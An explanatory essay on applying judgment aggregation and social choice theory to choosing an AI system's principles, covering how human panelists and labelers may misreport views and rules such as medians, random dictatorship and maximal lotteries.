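# Getting honest judgments from people who help choose an AI system's values

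## Why people may misreport when a group votes on AI principles

A few people inside a company usually decide how an AI system such as a chatbot should behave, including which requests it should answer, which it should refuse, and how it should treat contested questions. A growing body of work proposes asking many people for their views and combining the answers into one result. These people may help choose written principles, which the developer then uses to train or steer a model. Or they may compare and rate a model's answers, and the developer trains the model directly on their ratings. In *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) identify ways to use such input at almost every stage of development, from the decision to build a system to the principles that constrain it once it is running.

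In Constitutional AI, the best-known method that works from written principles, the model criticises and revises its own answers using a short list of principles called its "constitution". *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes this as a step from combining preferences to combining judgments. It calls the constitution "itself a social choice object", since somebody still has to decide whose principles to include and which one prevails when two conflict.

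For a group to choose an AI system's principles, its members' views have to be collected. But a participant who understands how the answers will be combined can sometimes get a result they prefer by misreporting what they think.

### A panel of three

Suppose a developer asks three panelists about activities that are legal but dangerous, such as climbing without ropes. They judge three propositions:

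- a: Adults may decide for themselves about legal risks.
- b: The model can inform them accurately about such risks.
- c: The model should answer questions about such risks.

Everyone agrees that c is true if and only if a and b are both true, so a and b are the premises and c is the conclusion. A person's judgment set is their yes or no answers to all the propositions.

| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
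| Panelist 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Panelist 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Panelist 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each panelist reasons consistently. Panelist 2 does not trust the model, Panelist 3 does not think adults should have the last word, and each draws the conclusion that follows from that view. Yet a majority accepts each premise, and a majority rejects the conclusion that follows from them. A developer who copied the bottom row into a constitution would be telling the model that both premises for answering are true but that it must not answer.

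The legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager described this pattern in 1986 for courts with several judges. It became the founding puzzle of judgment aggregation, the study of how to combine many people's judgment sets into one collective set when the propositions are logically connected.

*Strategy-proof judgment aggregation* (Dietrich and List, 2007) compares two common repairs. Here they produce opposite instructions from the same honest opinions. Under premise-based voting, the panel votes only on a and b, and the answer on c follows logically from the results. Both premises pass, so the model should answer. Under conclusion-based voting, the panel votes only on c, which fails by two to one, so the model should not answer.

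Now suppose each panelist cares only about whether the model answers. Panelist 3 wants c to fail. If she votes truthfully for b under premise-based voting, both premises pass and c follows. If she falsely denies b, then b fails by two to one, and c therefore fails too. Panelist 2 can do the same by denying a. Neither needs to know how the others will vote, because for someone who only wants c to fail, voting "no" on both premises never does worse than voting truthfully. If both do this, the recorded votes will be two to one against each premise, even though two of the three panelists accept each one.

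If the panel votes only on c, no one can get closer to what they want by answering falsely. Panelist 1 wants c and votes for it, while the other two do not and vote against it. The drawback is that the panel gives no collective reasons. The developer learns that the model should keep quiet about dangerous activities, but not whether the panel distrusts the model or distrusts adults. The difference matters because a more accurate model would address only the first concern.

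Deliberative democrats support premise-based voting because they want groups to reach decisions through reasons the group has endorsed. There is also a statistical argument that if each person is more likely right than wrong on each premise, then under suitable independence assumptions, premise-based voting reaches the true conclusion more often than a direct vote on it. But this argument assumes that people vote sincerely. Dietrich and List prove that when everyone cares only about the conclusion and votes accordingly, premise-based voting and a direct vote give the same collective answer on it. People who want the conclusion accepted say yes to every premise and people who don't say no to every premise, so the premise vote is effectively a vote on the conclusion.

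### Opportunity and incentive

People lie only if the rule makes a lie effective and they want what the lie would achieve. Dietrich and List define these two conditions separately.

Let Aᵢ be person i's judgment set, and let F be the rule that combines everyone's sets into one collective set, F(A₁, …, Aₙ). The rule is manipulable if, in some situation, the collective answer on a proposition p differs from person i's own answer, and i could make it match by submitting a different set Aᵢ* while the others' reports stay fixed. Whether this opportunity exists depends only on the rule. The rule is strategyproof if no participant, given their preferences, ever gains by misreporting, whatever the others report. Because the incentive to misreport depends on preferences, the same rule may be strategyproof for people with some kinds of preferences but not others.

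Premise-based voting, for example, is manipulable, as Panelist 3's lie shows. It is not strategyproof for outcome-oriented people, who care only about the collective answer on the conclusion, but it is strategyproof for reason-oriented people, who care only about the collective answers on the premises. If Panelist 3 were reason-oriented, she would gain nothing by lying, because she would lose the collective answer she believes on b without improving anything on a.

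People who weigh all the propositions equally have no reason to lie either. In *Strategyproof judgment aggregation under partial information*, Terzopoulou and Endriss prove this for cases built like this one. The group differs from Panelist 3 on a and c if she is honest, and on a and b if she lies, so lying doesn't reduce the number of disagreements.

What motivates panel members is an empirical question, as Dietrich and List say, but it is hard to believe that all of them care most about the reasons behind a decision. A person who volunteers because he wants chatbots to stop discussing drugs probably cares more about getting that decision than about the reasons the panel records for it.

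### Believing a proposition and wanting the group to adopt it

So far Panelist 3 has wanted the group to share her view of at least something, but people may not want even that. Dietrich and List imagine an oil company owner who believes that CO₂ emissions lead to global warming. The government will raise taxes on emissions if and only if the group accepts this claim, so the owner hopes the group won't accept it.

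No voting rule helps when someone wants the group to reject a proposition that he believes is true. He will vote no even in a simple majority vote on that proposition alone, which offers no opportunity for manipulation in the sense just defined. He will also say no if he is made dictator. A dictatorship is non-manipulable because the dictator's report always becomes the group's answer, but it is not strategyproof for a dictator with his preferences.

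A strategyproof rule may therefore elicit wishes rather than beliefs, because it assures participants that they can do no better than to name the collective answer they want. Whether that answer matches what they believe probably varies across the propositions in the example. Most people who accept a, a claim about what adults may do, will also want the panel to adopt it. But b is a claim about the accuracy of a piece of software, and a panelist who sells advice to climbers might know that the model is accurate and still want the panel to deny it.

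Misreporting may not bother a developer who only wants to learn what people want. If "accepting" a proposition means wanting the group to act on it, then what people report mostly matches what they accept. But no voting rule will solve the problem if the developer also wants to know whether proposition b is true.

### What the theorems rule out

Dietrich and List prove that when people may submit any complete and consistent judgment set, a rule offers no opportunity for manipulation if and only if it is independent and monotonic.

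Independence means that the collective answer on p depends only on people's answers on p. In symbols, if p ∈ Aᵢ ⇔ p ∈ Aᵢ* for every person i, then p ∈ F(A₁, …, Aₙ) ⇔ p ∈ F(A₁*, …, Aₙ*). Monotonicity means that extra support for p never makes the group stop accepting it. If person i switches from rejecting p to accepting it while nobody else changes, then p ∈ F(A₁, …, Aᵢ, …, Aₙ) ⇒ p ∈ F(A₁, …, Aᵢ*, …, Aₙ).

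Under an independent and monotonic rule, someone who disagrees with the group about p cannot reverse the group's judgment on p by misreporting. Her answers on other propositions don't affect that judgment, so she could change it only through her answer on p. Changing that answer would add a vote for the side she opposes, and monotonicity ensures that an added vote cannot make that side lose.

For the other direction, if monotonicity fails, then in some case added support for p makes the group drop p, so an opponent of p can defeat it by pretending to support it. If independence fails, then two sets of reports have identical answers on p but different collective results on p. If we change one set into the other one person at a time, at some step the group's answer on p flips even though the person whose report changed gave the same answer on p both times. One of the two results disagrees with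 that answer, so someone whose honest report leads to that result could get the other one by submitting the other report.

Premise-based voting does not satisfy independence. If Panelist 3 denies b instead of voting honestly, the panelists' individual answers on c are still yes, no, and no, but the collective answer on c changes.

The same two properties also determine whether a rule is strategyproof for a broad class of people. A person belongs to this class if they like one collective set at least as well as another whenever it matches their own views everywhere the other does, and perhaps elsewhere too. For this whole class, a rule is strategyproof if and only if it is non-manipulable. The oil-company owner is not in this class.

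Independent rules tend to give inconsistent results, as majority voting did in the table. How much this matters depends on how closely the propositions are logically connected. A proposition p conditionally entails q if there is a set Y of other propositions on the agenda, consistent with p and consistent with ¬q (the negation of q), such that p, ¬q and Y cannot all be true. An agenda is path-connected if a chain of conditional entailments leads from any proposition on it to any other, leaving aside those that are true or false by logic alone. Dietrich and List prove that, on a path-connected agenda, only dictatorships meet all four of these conditions: they are non-manipulable, they work for every possible combination of judgment sets, they always give complete and consistent results, and they are responsive, meaning that every proposition passes under some reports and fails under others.

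The three panelists illustrate the idea behind the proof. Since the rule is independent and monotonic, one can ask which coalitions are big enough to carry a given proposition. The chains of entailment make these coalitions the same for every proposition, because if everyone accepts Y and some coalition carries p, the group must also accept whatever p and Y together entail, even if only that coalition supports it. Now suppose that any two panelists are enough. Panelists 1 and 2 carry a, and Panelists 1 and 3 carry b. Because a and b together entail c, the group must accept c, which only Panelist 1 supports. Panelist 1 alone must therefore be enough to carry c, and hence any other proposition.

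In general, the overlap of any two winning coalitions must also be a winning coalition. The overlap of all of them therefore wins too, so it must contain at least one person. That person belongs to every winning coalition, so nothing passes unless they accept it. Because the group must accept either p or ¬p, everything they accept passes.

Dietrich and List's result does not apply directly to the panel, because they put the link itself, "c if and only if a and b", on the agenda, so that people can vote on it too. The panelists take the link for granted, and Terzopoulou and Endriss point out that the agenda is then not path-connected. A few other rules are then possible. Nehring and Puppe (2007), in *Consistent Judgement Aggregation*, show that an independent and monotonic rule that always gives complete and consistent results, and can in principle reach any of them, must be an oligarchy,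 meaning that the group accepts a, b or c only if every member of some fixed set of people accepts it. If that set includes everybody, the participants are equals, but each has a veto, and this panel would reject all three propositions.

The veto always favours "no" here because c requires both premises. If either premise were enough to justify c, the default would be "yes" on everything. Now consider a slightly more complex link, in which the model should answer when a holds and either b or d does, where d states that the model can direct people to a reliable human source. With this link, Nehring and Puppe's result leaves only dictatorships. Real principles for AI systems contain many conditions like this.

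Tolerating an occasional contradiction mostly fails to avoid this problem. *AND Testing and Robust Judgement Aggregation* (2019) shows that if the group applies the same voting function to a, b and "a and b", and the results are consistent in typical cases, the function is close to an oligarchy.

These results are related to the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved separately in the 1970s. The theorem covers elections in which people rank options and a rule picks the winner. If voters may hold any ranking, at least three options can win, and the rule always picks a single winner, then only a dictatorship is strategyproof. Picking one winner is not itself a case of judgment aggregation, so *Models of Manipulation on Aggregation of Binary Evaluations* (2012) uses three definitions of strategyproofness, each a natural counterpart of the one in the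 theorem. Similar limits hold when the group must produce a whole ranking. In *The Impossibility of Strategyproof Rank Aggregation*, Eberl and Lederer (2026) prove that no strategyproof rule for rankings can also meet a basic requirement of respect for majorities.

### Answers on a scale

Some questions about an AI system call for a number. A panel might have to say, on a scale from 0 to 100, how cautious a model should be with medical questions. Suppose the honest answers are 20, 30 and 70, which average 40. The panelist who favors 70 thinks this is too low, so they report 100 instead and raise the average to 50. A labeler whose ratings help train a model has the same reason to exaggerate if the training averages ratings.

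The median, the answer in the middle, is 30, and it stays at 30 when the panelist at 70 reports 100. She can move it only by reporting a number below 30, which takes it further from her own view. Similarly, the panelist at 20 can move it only by reporting a number above 30, and the panelist at 30 already has the result they want. Dietrich and List (2026), in *Collective intelligence through aggregation*, call a rule manipulable if someone can move the collective value towards their own by misreporting. By this definition, the average is manipulable and the median is not. Bachmann and colleagues recommend median-based procedures for a similar reason when a group has to set a numerical threshold, such as the maximum bias allowed in a system for filtering job applications before it can be deployed.

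The median can also be accurate. In 1907 the statistician Francis Galton reported that some 800 visitors to an English agricultural fair had guessed the weight of an ox. Their median guess was 1,207 pounds, and the ox weighed 1,198.

When several questions are connected, the median answers to them can be inconsistent with each other. Dietrich and List give the example of three experts who estimate a country's output per worker, its number of workers, and its total output, which is the product of the first two. Each expert's figures are consistent. The medians are 106 thousand euros, 26 million workers and 2,900 billion euros, but 106 thousand times 26 million is 2,756 billion.

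The 2026 paper shows that when the constraints tie together three or more questions that are not already in conflict two at a time, any rule can be manipulated if it accepts all consistent reports, always gives consistent results, treats all people alike, and is neutral between any two judgment sets over which the group is split. This result covers the three panelists even when nobody votes on the link. The veto rule is not a counterexample, because it is biased towards "no" and so is not neutral.

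People can still gain by misreporting when they are asked for degrees of confidence. In *The impossibility of non-manipulable probability aggregation*, Dietrich and List (2023) show that, except in trivial cases, every rule that preserves consensus and is not a dictatorship lets someone pull the group's probability towards the one they actually hold by reporting a different one.

### Ways out

An impossibility theorem is only as strong as its conditions, and a group might reasonably give up one of them.

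A group can give up completeness, which means leaving some propositions undecided. Conclusion-based voting does this by leaving the premises undecided. Another option is to require a supermajority for every proposition. Dietrich and List report that, with n voters, such a rule is sure to be consistent if and only if the required number of votes m satisfies m > n − n/z, where z is the size of the largest set of propositions on the agenda that cannot all be true together but could be if any one were removed. If the group takes it as fixed that a and b together imply c, then a, b and "not c" form such a set, so z is 3 and a panel of 1,000 would need 667 votes to accept any proposition. A conclusion that rested on ten premises would raise z to 11 and the threshold to 910 votes. In a long constitution with many contested principles, this rule could leave many of them undecided.

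A group can also give up independence and decide the premises first. For questions on a scale, it takes the median answer to each basic question and calculates the other answers from those medians. The results are always consistent, and nobody can manipulate the premises. However, people can still manipulate the conclusion, and someone has to decide which questions count as basic.

A group can also try to prevent misreporting by keeping people from knowing each other's votes. Terzopoulou and Endriss assume that people lie only if the lie might help and cannot hurt. Under the plurality rule, the group adopts the complete judgment set that the most people submitted, and a fixed order breaks ties. Participants with full information can manipulate this rule. With eight or more participants who know nothing about the others' judgments, nobody has a safe lie, since abandoning their true judgment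 set could make it lose. The rule suits short ballots. Twenty logically independent principles allow more than a million judgment sets, so hardly any two participants would agree on all twenty, and the tie-breaking order would largely determine the result.

Keeping people from knowing how others will vote does less to prevent lying under premise-based voting. Someone who cares only about getting the conclusion rejected can lie without that information, because voting "no" on every premise is always safe. People who care mostly about the conclusion but a little about the premises have more reason to be honest. Suppose Panelist 3 has such preferences and does not know how the other two will vote on a and b. If they both reject a, then c fails anyway, and her lie about b may only lead the group to reject a premise she believes is true. So she stays honest. Terzopoulou and Endriss prove that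 hiding the others' votes on two premises is enough to keep such people honest, however many premises there are. They also show that another rule, which picks the submitted judgment set closest on average to all the others, can sometimes be manipulated with no information about the others' votes. Their results assume extremely cautious participants, so they do not cover someone who would accept a small risk for a likely gain.

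The difficulty of working out a useful lie protects even less against misreporting. Endriss, Grandi and Porello (2012) prove in *Complexity of Judgment Aggregation* that deciding whether a person can manipulate premise-based voting is NP-complete, which means that no known method solves every large case quickly. They rightly warn against reading too much into this result, since Panelist 3 found her lie without a computer.

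Finally, majority voting on each proposition can work if the participants' views have enough structure in common. It is independent and monotonic, and its one defect is that the resulting judgments can contradict each other. Shared structure prevents this. One example is unidimensional alignment, where people can stand in a line so that, on every proposition, all the supporters are on one side of all the opponents. The three panelists cannot stand in such a line. Whether real panels can is an empirical question, and the answer may depend on what happens before they vote.

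The following sections examine remedies that go further than these. One is to decide partly by lottery. If only dictatorships are safe from misreporting, a group can at least pick the dictator at random from all the participants, a rule known as random dictatorship. There are also less extreme ways to use chance.

Another way to get honest answers is to score them and reward honesty. Nobody has an answer key for a proposition like *a*, so the score has to come from comparing each person's answer with other people's. Scoring is meant to draw out people's beliefs rather than their wishes. It might get even the oil-company owner to answer honestly, if the reward were larger than his tax bill.

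The remaining remedy is discussion before the vote. It may give people information they lacked, lead them to care more about reasons, or align their disagreements along a single dimension. It also gives them another chance to mislead each other, and in 2007 Dietrich and List left open the question of how people behave strategically in such discussions.

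## Deciding by lottery

Under random dictatorship, every participant submits a complete judgment set. The organisers then draw one participant, with equal chances for all, and the group adopts that person's whole set. This solves two problems that the panel of three ran into, because participants have no reason to lie and the collective answers never contradict each other.

### Why honesty is safe

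Suppose n people take part. Let uᵢ(S) be how much person i values the group's adopting the set S. If she submits the set R and the others submit Aⱼ, her expected value is

(1/n) · uᵢ(R) + (1/n) · Σ uᵢ(Aⱼ), summing over everyone else.

Her report appears only in the first term, because the second covers the cases where the draw picks somebody else. She should therefore submit the set she would most like the group to adopt. If that is her honest set, honesty is a dominant strategy, meaning it does at least as well as any lie, whatever the others report. Honesty would still be best if she knew in advance whom the draw would pick. *Verifiably Truthful Mechanisms* (2014) calls rules with this stronger property "universally truthful".

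The proof assumes only that no one prefers another set of judgments to their own. This is true of outcome-oriented people, reason-oriented people, and people who weigh all the propositions equally. The oil-company owner doesn't meet this condition, and would still submit the judgments he wants adopted rather than the ones he believes.

The guarantee is also somewhat weak for people who care about outcomes. If Panelist 3 cares only about rejecting c, a false "no" on b neither helps nor hurts her.

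Consistency is easier to prove. The group adopts one of the submitted ballots, so the result is consistent if the organisers accept only consistent ballots. Endriss and Grandi report in *Binary Aggregation by Selection of the Most Representative Voter* that any rule that gives consistent results under every possible logical link between propositions must always adopt one of the submitted ballots.

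The group accepts each proposition with a probability equal to its share of support. On the panel of three, that probability is 2/3 for a, 2/3 for b and 1/3 for c.

It matters that one draw settles everything. Suppose the organisers drew a new person for each proposition. The three probabilities would stay the same, but the draws would be independent, and the combinations would come out like this:

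| a | b | c | Probability | Consistent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 2/3 · 2/3 · 1/3 = 4/27 | Yes |
| Yes | No | No | 2/3 · 1/3 · 2/3 = 4/27 | Yes |
| No | Yes | No | 1/3 · 2/3 · 2/3 = 4/27 | Yes |
| No | No | No | 1/3 · 1/3 · 2/3 = 2/27 | Yes |
| Yes | Yes | No | 2/3 · 2/3 · 2/3 = 8/27 | No |
| Yes | No | Yes | 2/3 · 1/3 · 1/3 = 2/27 | No |
| No | Yes | Yes | 1/3 · 2/3 · 1/3 = 2/27 | No |
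| No | No | Yes | 1/3 · 1/3 · 1/3 = 1/27 | No |

The inconsistent rows add up to 13/27, so the panel would contradict itself almost half the time.

Drawing separately for a and b and then deducing c would restore consistency, but it would also bring back the incentive to lie. If everyone is honest, c passes with probability 2/3 · 2/3 = 4/9. If Panelist 3 falsely denies b, only one of the three panelists supports b, and the probability that c passes falls to 2/3 · 1/3 = 2/9.

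### Which other lotteries are safe

A less drastic use of chance might give more weight to what most people want. *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance* (Gibbard, 1977) shows exactly how far a rule can do this without giving voters a reason to misreport their preferences. In the paper, voters rank a list of options without ties, and a rule turns the rankings into a probability for each option. The rule is strategyproof if no voter can raise her expected utility by misreporting her ranking, whatever numerical utilities underlie her true ranking.

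Voters have no reason to lie about their rankings under random dictatorship, which adopts the top choice of a randomly chosen voter. The same is true of a rule that collects everyone's rankings, draws two options at random, and uses the rankings to hold a majority vote between them. A false ranking can change that result only if it reverses the voter's true order of the two options, and then she gets the one she likes less. Voters also have no reason to lie if a coin toss decides which of the two rules to use.

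Gibbard proved that every strategyproof rule must be a lottery over unilateral rules, in which only one person's ballot can affect the outcome, and duple rules, in which only two fixed options can ever win. Each rule in the lottery must also meet two conditions. Moving an option up a ballot must never lower its probability of winning, and swapping two neighbouring options on a ballot may shift probability between those two but must not change any other option's probability.

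Some familiar voting methods have a randomised version that fits this description. *Weighted Voting Via No-Regret Learning* (Haghtalab, Noothigattu and Procaccia, 2017) gives the example of Borda scoring, in which an option earns one point for each option ranked below it on a ballot. In the randomised version, each option wins with probability proportional to its points, which makes the rule a lottery over unilateral rules. With three options, this is the same as drawing a voter at random and then choosing her favourite with probability 2/3 and her second choice with probability 1/3, so nobody gains by lying. But even if all the voters have the same favourite, it loses a third of the time.

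That defect leads back to random dictatorship. Suppose there are at least three options, and require that an option wins for certain whenever everyone ranks it first. A lottery over rules can guarantee this only if every rule in the lottery does. A duple rule restricted to X and Y fails when everyone's favourite is Z. A unilateral rule that depends only on Ann's ballot must choose Z when everyone ranks Z first, so it must choose Z whenever Ann ranks Z first. The same holds for every other option, so the rule always chooses Ann's favourite. The lottery can therefore contain only dictatorships. If it also treats voters alike, each voter has the same chance of being the dictator.

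Gibbard called his examples unattractive and described lotteries over unilateral and duple rules as "grossly defective as a way of making community decisions".

The theorem applies to judgment aggregation if each consistent judgment set counts as an option. The panel of three has four such sets. If people might rank those four in any order, random dictatorship is the only strategyproof rule that respects unanimity and treats people alike. If some rankings can be ruled out, other rules may also meet these conditions, as the median does for questions on a scale.

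Hiding voters' rankings from one another hardly helps. In *Stronger Impossibility Results for Strategy-Proof Voting with i.i.d. Beliefs*, Leung, Lui and Pass (2018) assume that each voter doesn't know the others' rankings and believes they are drawn independently from one population. They require honesty to be each voter's best strategy under every such belief, and they allow the rule to fail unanimity with a small probability ε. Any such rule that treats voters alike still gives each option a probability within a constant times ε of its probability under random dictatorship.

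### What the draw costs

A lottery sometimes picks an unrepresentative person, but there is a limit to how bad the result is on average. Let d(A, B) be the number of propositions on which judgment sets A and B differ. The total disagreement with a collective set S is the sum of d(S, Aⱼ) over all n participants, where Aⱼ is participant j's judgment set. Let S* be the consistent set with the smallest total disagreement, D*.

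If the draw picks person i, the total is the sum of d(Aᵢ, Aⱼ) over everyone else. By the triangle inequality,

d(Aᵢ, Aⱼ) ≤ d(Aᵢ, S*) + d(S*, Aⱼ).

Adding this up over all pairs of different people, in both orders, counts each person's distance to S* 2(n − 1) times, so the sum is at most 2(n − 1)D*. Each person has a 1/n chance of being i, so the expected total is the sum divided by n, which is at most 2(1 − 1/n) · D*.

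Alon, Feldman and colleagues (2009), in *Strategyproof Approximation Mechanisms for Location on Networks*, found the same bound for choosing where to put a facility, such as a library, when citizens report where they want it and each wants it close by. If the road network is a ring, a strategyproof rule that doesn't use chance can make people's total distance from the facility exceed the minimum by a factor that grows in proportion to the number of people, while a random draw keeps the total below twice the minimum on average.

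On the panel of three, any two panelists differ on two of the three answers, so the total disagreement is 4 whoever wins the lottery, and no consistent set of answers does better. For the panelists who wanted caution levels of 20, 30 and 70, the lottery does worse than the median. The median gives a total distance of 50, while a random draw averages 66.7, which is 4/3 as much and exactly the upper limit on that ratio for three people. Since the median is also strategyproof in this case, a lottery would be a bad choice.

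The bound is also tight for larger groups. Suppose 99 people submit the same set and one person disagrees with them on all ten propositions. Adopting the majority's set leaves 10 disagreements, the minimum. The lottery has a 99% chance of the same result and a 1% chance of binding everybody to the one dissenter's view, which leaves 990 disagreements. The average is 19.8, or 1.98 times the minimum, but that figure alone doesn't show the risk of the much worse result.

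Picking the most representative ballot would avoid that risk. The total disagreement of a randomly drawn ballot averages less than twice the minimum, so at least one ballot must do that well. Endriss and Grandi recommend choosing the ballot with the least total disagreement, which in this example is the majority's set. However, Terzopoulou and Endriss showed that this rule can be manipulated even by someone who knows nothing about the others' votes.

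Random dictatorship also misses compromises. Suppose three panelists vote on three unrelated principles, and each accepts a different one and rejects the other two. The two who lose the draw each disagree with the result on two principles, so each panelist expects 4/3 disagreements. Rejecting all three principles would leave each of them with exactly one. They could get this result by agreeing to lie and reject everything on their ballots. None of them would do it alone, since an honest ballot is better whatever the other two do. Alon and colleagues note the same weakness in their setting, where no individual can manipulate the draw but groups can on some networks.

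The rule can't be changed to choose such compromises and still be strategyproof. Gibbard proved that when there are at least three options, a strategyproof rule that never produces a lottery when everyone would prefer a different one must be a dictatorship with no randomness.

### Lotteries that follow majorities

A different lottery works better than drawing a person at random if the aim is to respect majorities and use chance only where they conflict. Suppose nine panelists choose among three draft policies, X, Y and Z. Three rank them X, Y, Z; three rank them Y, Z, X; and three rank them Z, X, Y. Six of the nine prefer X to Y, six prefer Y to Z, and six prefer Z to X, so whichever policy wins, a majority prefers another.

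The margin matrix M records, for each pair, how many people prefer the row option minus how many prefer the column option:

| | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0 | 3 | −3 |
| Y | −3 | 0 | 3 |
| Z | 3 | −3 | 0 |

A maximal lottery is a probability distribution p over the options such that pᵀMq ≥ 0 for every other distribution q. In words, if one draws an option from p and a rival from q, the expected margin never favours the rival. It is enough to check p against each single option:

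- Against X: 3p(Z) − 3p(Y) ≥ 0
- Against Y: 3p(X) − 3p(Z) ≥ 0
- Against Z: 3p(Y) − 3p(X) ≥ 0

Together these give p(Z) ≥ p(Y) ≥ p(X) ≥ p(Z), so each policy gets probability 1/3. The same calculation describes a game in which two players each name a policy and the winner collects the margin. A maximal lottery is an optimal strategy for this game, so at least one always exists, and a computer can find one quickly.

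The maximal lottery always chooses an option that beats every other in head-to-head majority votes (a Condorcet winner). If 99 people prefer one option and 1 person prefers another, the second option has no chance of being chosen.

Unlike random dictatorship, this lottery does not guarantee that honesty is a panelist's best strategy. If one panelist who ranks the policies X, Y, Z reports Y, X, Z instead, X's margin over Y falls from 3 to 1 and the other margins stay the same. In a three-way cycle like this one, each option's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two, so the new lottery gives 3/7 to X, 3/7 to Y and 1/7 to Z. By understating her support for X, she has made both X and Y more likely and Z, the policy she likes least, less likely. She gains however strongly she feels about each policy. Under random dictatorship, the same lie would have reduced X's chance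 from 3/9 to 2/9 and raised Y's by 1/9.

### Training models towards maximal lotteries

*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) proposes using this rule to train language models. In standard RLHF, developers use labelers' comparisons to fit a reward model that gives each answer a single score, then train the language model to produce high-scoring answers. In an idealised setting the reward model ranks answers by their Borda scores, and Borda can overrule a majority. Suppose two people rank three colours red, green, blue and three people rank them blue, red, green. If a first place earns 2 points, a second place 1 and a third place 0, red wins with 7 points to blue's 6 and green's 2, although three of the five people like blue best.

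Their alternative is a family of methods called Nash learning from human feedback. The model trains against an opponent instead of maximizing a score, and each learns to give answers that people prefer to the other's. Maura-Rivero and colleagues prove that the equilibrium is the maximal lottery, provided that people who are indifferent between two answers pick one at random.

They tested this with Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, on one question, "Which is your favourite colour?" For each test they generated 2,048 comparisons from an artificial population. With the five people above, the RLHF model answered red almost every time and the model trained towards a maximal lottery answered blue. When they removed green, which nobody had ranked above red, the RLHF model switched to blue and the other model didn't change. When the preferences formed a cycle, the RLHF model settled on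 one colour, which happened to be green, while the other model gave each colour about a third of the time.

These tests confirm the theory in a very simple case. They don't show what happens when labelers are dishonest, because the artificial population always reported its true preferences. The example with nine panelists suggests that labelers who understood the method could exploit it.

*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) surveys this work and adds a reason to favor maximal lotteries. Comparisons between two answers show which one each person prefers but not how strongly, so any rule based on them can produce less welfare than the best possible policy. Suppose labelers choose with some randomness, and η measures how reliably they pick the answer they value more. When η is large, the best policy can produce up to about η/2 times as much welfare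 as maximal lotteries, and no rule that gets one anonymous comparison per person can guarantee a smaller gap. For standard reward learning without a penalty for drifting from the original model, the worst-case factor is at least about η. The guarantee for maximal lotteries, too, assumes that labelers are not trying to steer the result.

The survey also points out that adding a near-copy of an answer can affect a maximal lottery, however small the difference, even though adding an exact copy doesn't. This weakness is likely to come up in practice because language models produce many paraphrases of the same answer.

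### A weaker guarantee of honesty

Under Gibbard's strict definition, a lie succeeds if it would raise the voter's expected utility for even one set of utilities that fits her ranking. Brandt and Lederer (2024), in *Weak Strategyproofness in Randomized Social Choice*, study a milder requirement called weak strategyproofness, under which a lie succeeds only if it would raise her expected utility for every set of utilities that fits her ranking.

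Far more rules pass this test. One of them picks any option that more than half the voters rank first. If there is no such option, it draws with equal chances from all the options that anybody ranks first. Suppose 50 of 100 voters rank Y first, 49 rank X first, and one ranks Z first. No option has a majority, so each has a 1/3 chance of winning. Suppose one of X's supporters ranks the options X, Y, Z and values them at 1, u and 0. If she votes honestly, her expected value is (1 + u)/3. If she switches her vote to Y, Y wins with 51 votes and she gets u. She therefore gains by lying if u is more than 1/2. The rule still counts as weakly strategyproof, because another voter with the same ranking and a lower u would lose by telling the same lie. A developer who worries about tactical voters should not find this very reassuring, since u is above 1/2 whenever the value she places on Y is closer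 to X's than to Z's.

The results can be odd. In the same example, the option with a single supporter has a 1/3 chance of being chosen, compared with 1/100 under random dictatorship.

Brandt and Lederer also prove weak strategyproofness for a large class of rules that give each option a score and choose it with probability proportional to that score. One of these rules uses the square of the number of first-place votes as the score. If 99 voters favor one option and 1 favors another, the minority option's chance is 1 in 9,802, compared with 1 in 100 when probability is proportional to the votes themselves. Using higher powers brings the rule as close as one likes to always choosing the option with the most first-place votes. Nothing similar is possible under Gibbard's strict definition, by which no strategyproof rule can guarantee a Condorcet winner more than a 2/m chance when there are m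 options.

Squaring the votes brings back a familiar kind of tactical voting. Suppose 50 voters rank Y first, 49 rank Z first, and one ranks X first. The X voter values X at 1, Y at 0.9 and Z at 0. Voting honestly gives her an expected value of 0.459, while switching to Y gives her 0.468. Under random dictatorship, switching would lower her expected value slightly, from 0.460 to 0.459.

Even the weak requirement conflicts with other reasonable ones. Brandt and Lederer prove that with at least five options, every weakly strategyproof rule that uses only majority margins and treats the options alike will sometimes choose an option that everyone likes less than another. Other rules pick a set of options and draw from it with equal chances. With at least five options and an odd number of voters, five or more, such a rule cannot be weakly strategyproof if it always elects a Condorcet winner and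 never chooses an option that everyone likes less than another. The two researchers suspect that no rule at all can meet these three conditions together. Guarantees of intermediate strength don't seem to help much either. Lederer's *Strategyproof Randomized Social Choice for Restricted Sets of Utility Functions* requires only that voters whose utilities belong to a chosen set can't gain by lying, and Brandt and Lederer report that this kind of guarantee is still incompatible with always electing Condorcet winners.

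The problem is harder when voters are indifferent between some options, as most people would be with a long list of principles. With at least four voters and four options, any weakly strategyproof rule that treats all voters alike and all options alike will sometimes produce a lottery that could be improved for somebody without making anyone else worse off. A version of random dictatorship can still be used. The organisers draw a random order of voters, the first voter narrows the list to her favourites, the second narrows it further, and so on. If Panelist 3 cares only about rejecting c, she can leave every set that rejects c on the list, and the next person chooses among them.

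### If the draw picks an extremist

The obvious objection to random dictatorship is that the person drawn may hold appalling views. In a group of 100, each person has a 1% chance of writing the whole constitution. Several replies are possible, and they affect honesty differently.

The organisers could first rule out any options they consider unacceptable. The winner of the draw would then get her favourite of the rest. Individuals still have no reason to lie, because each person's ballot matters only if the draw picks her. But the result can be further from people's views on average. According to *Mechanism Design for Facility Location Games with Candidate Locations* (2020), the bound on this average distance rises from 2 − 2/n to 3 − 2/n times the minimum, because the nearest permitted option may lie some way from the winner's own view, on the side away from everyone else. For 100 people,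 the bound rises from 1.98 to 2.98. *On Voting and Facility Location* (2015) shows that no strategyproof rule without chance can guarantee a ratio below 3 when the options are fixed.

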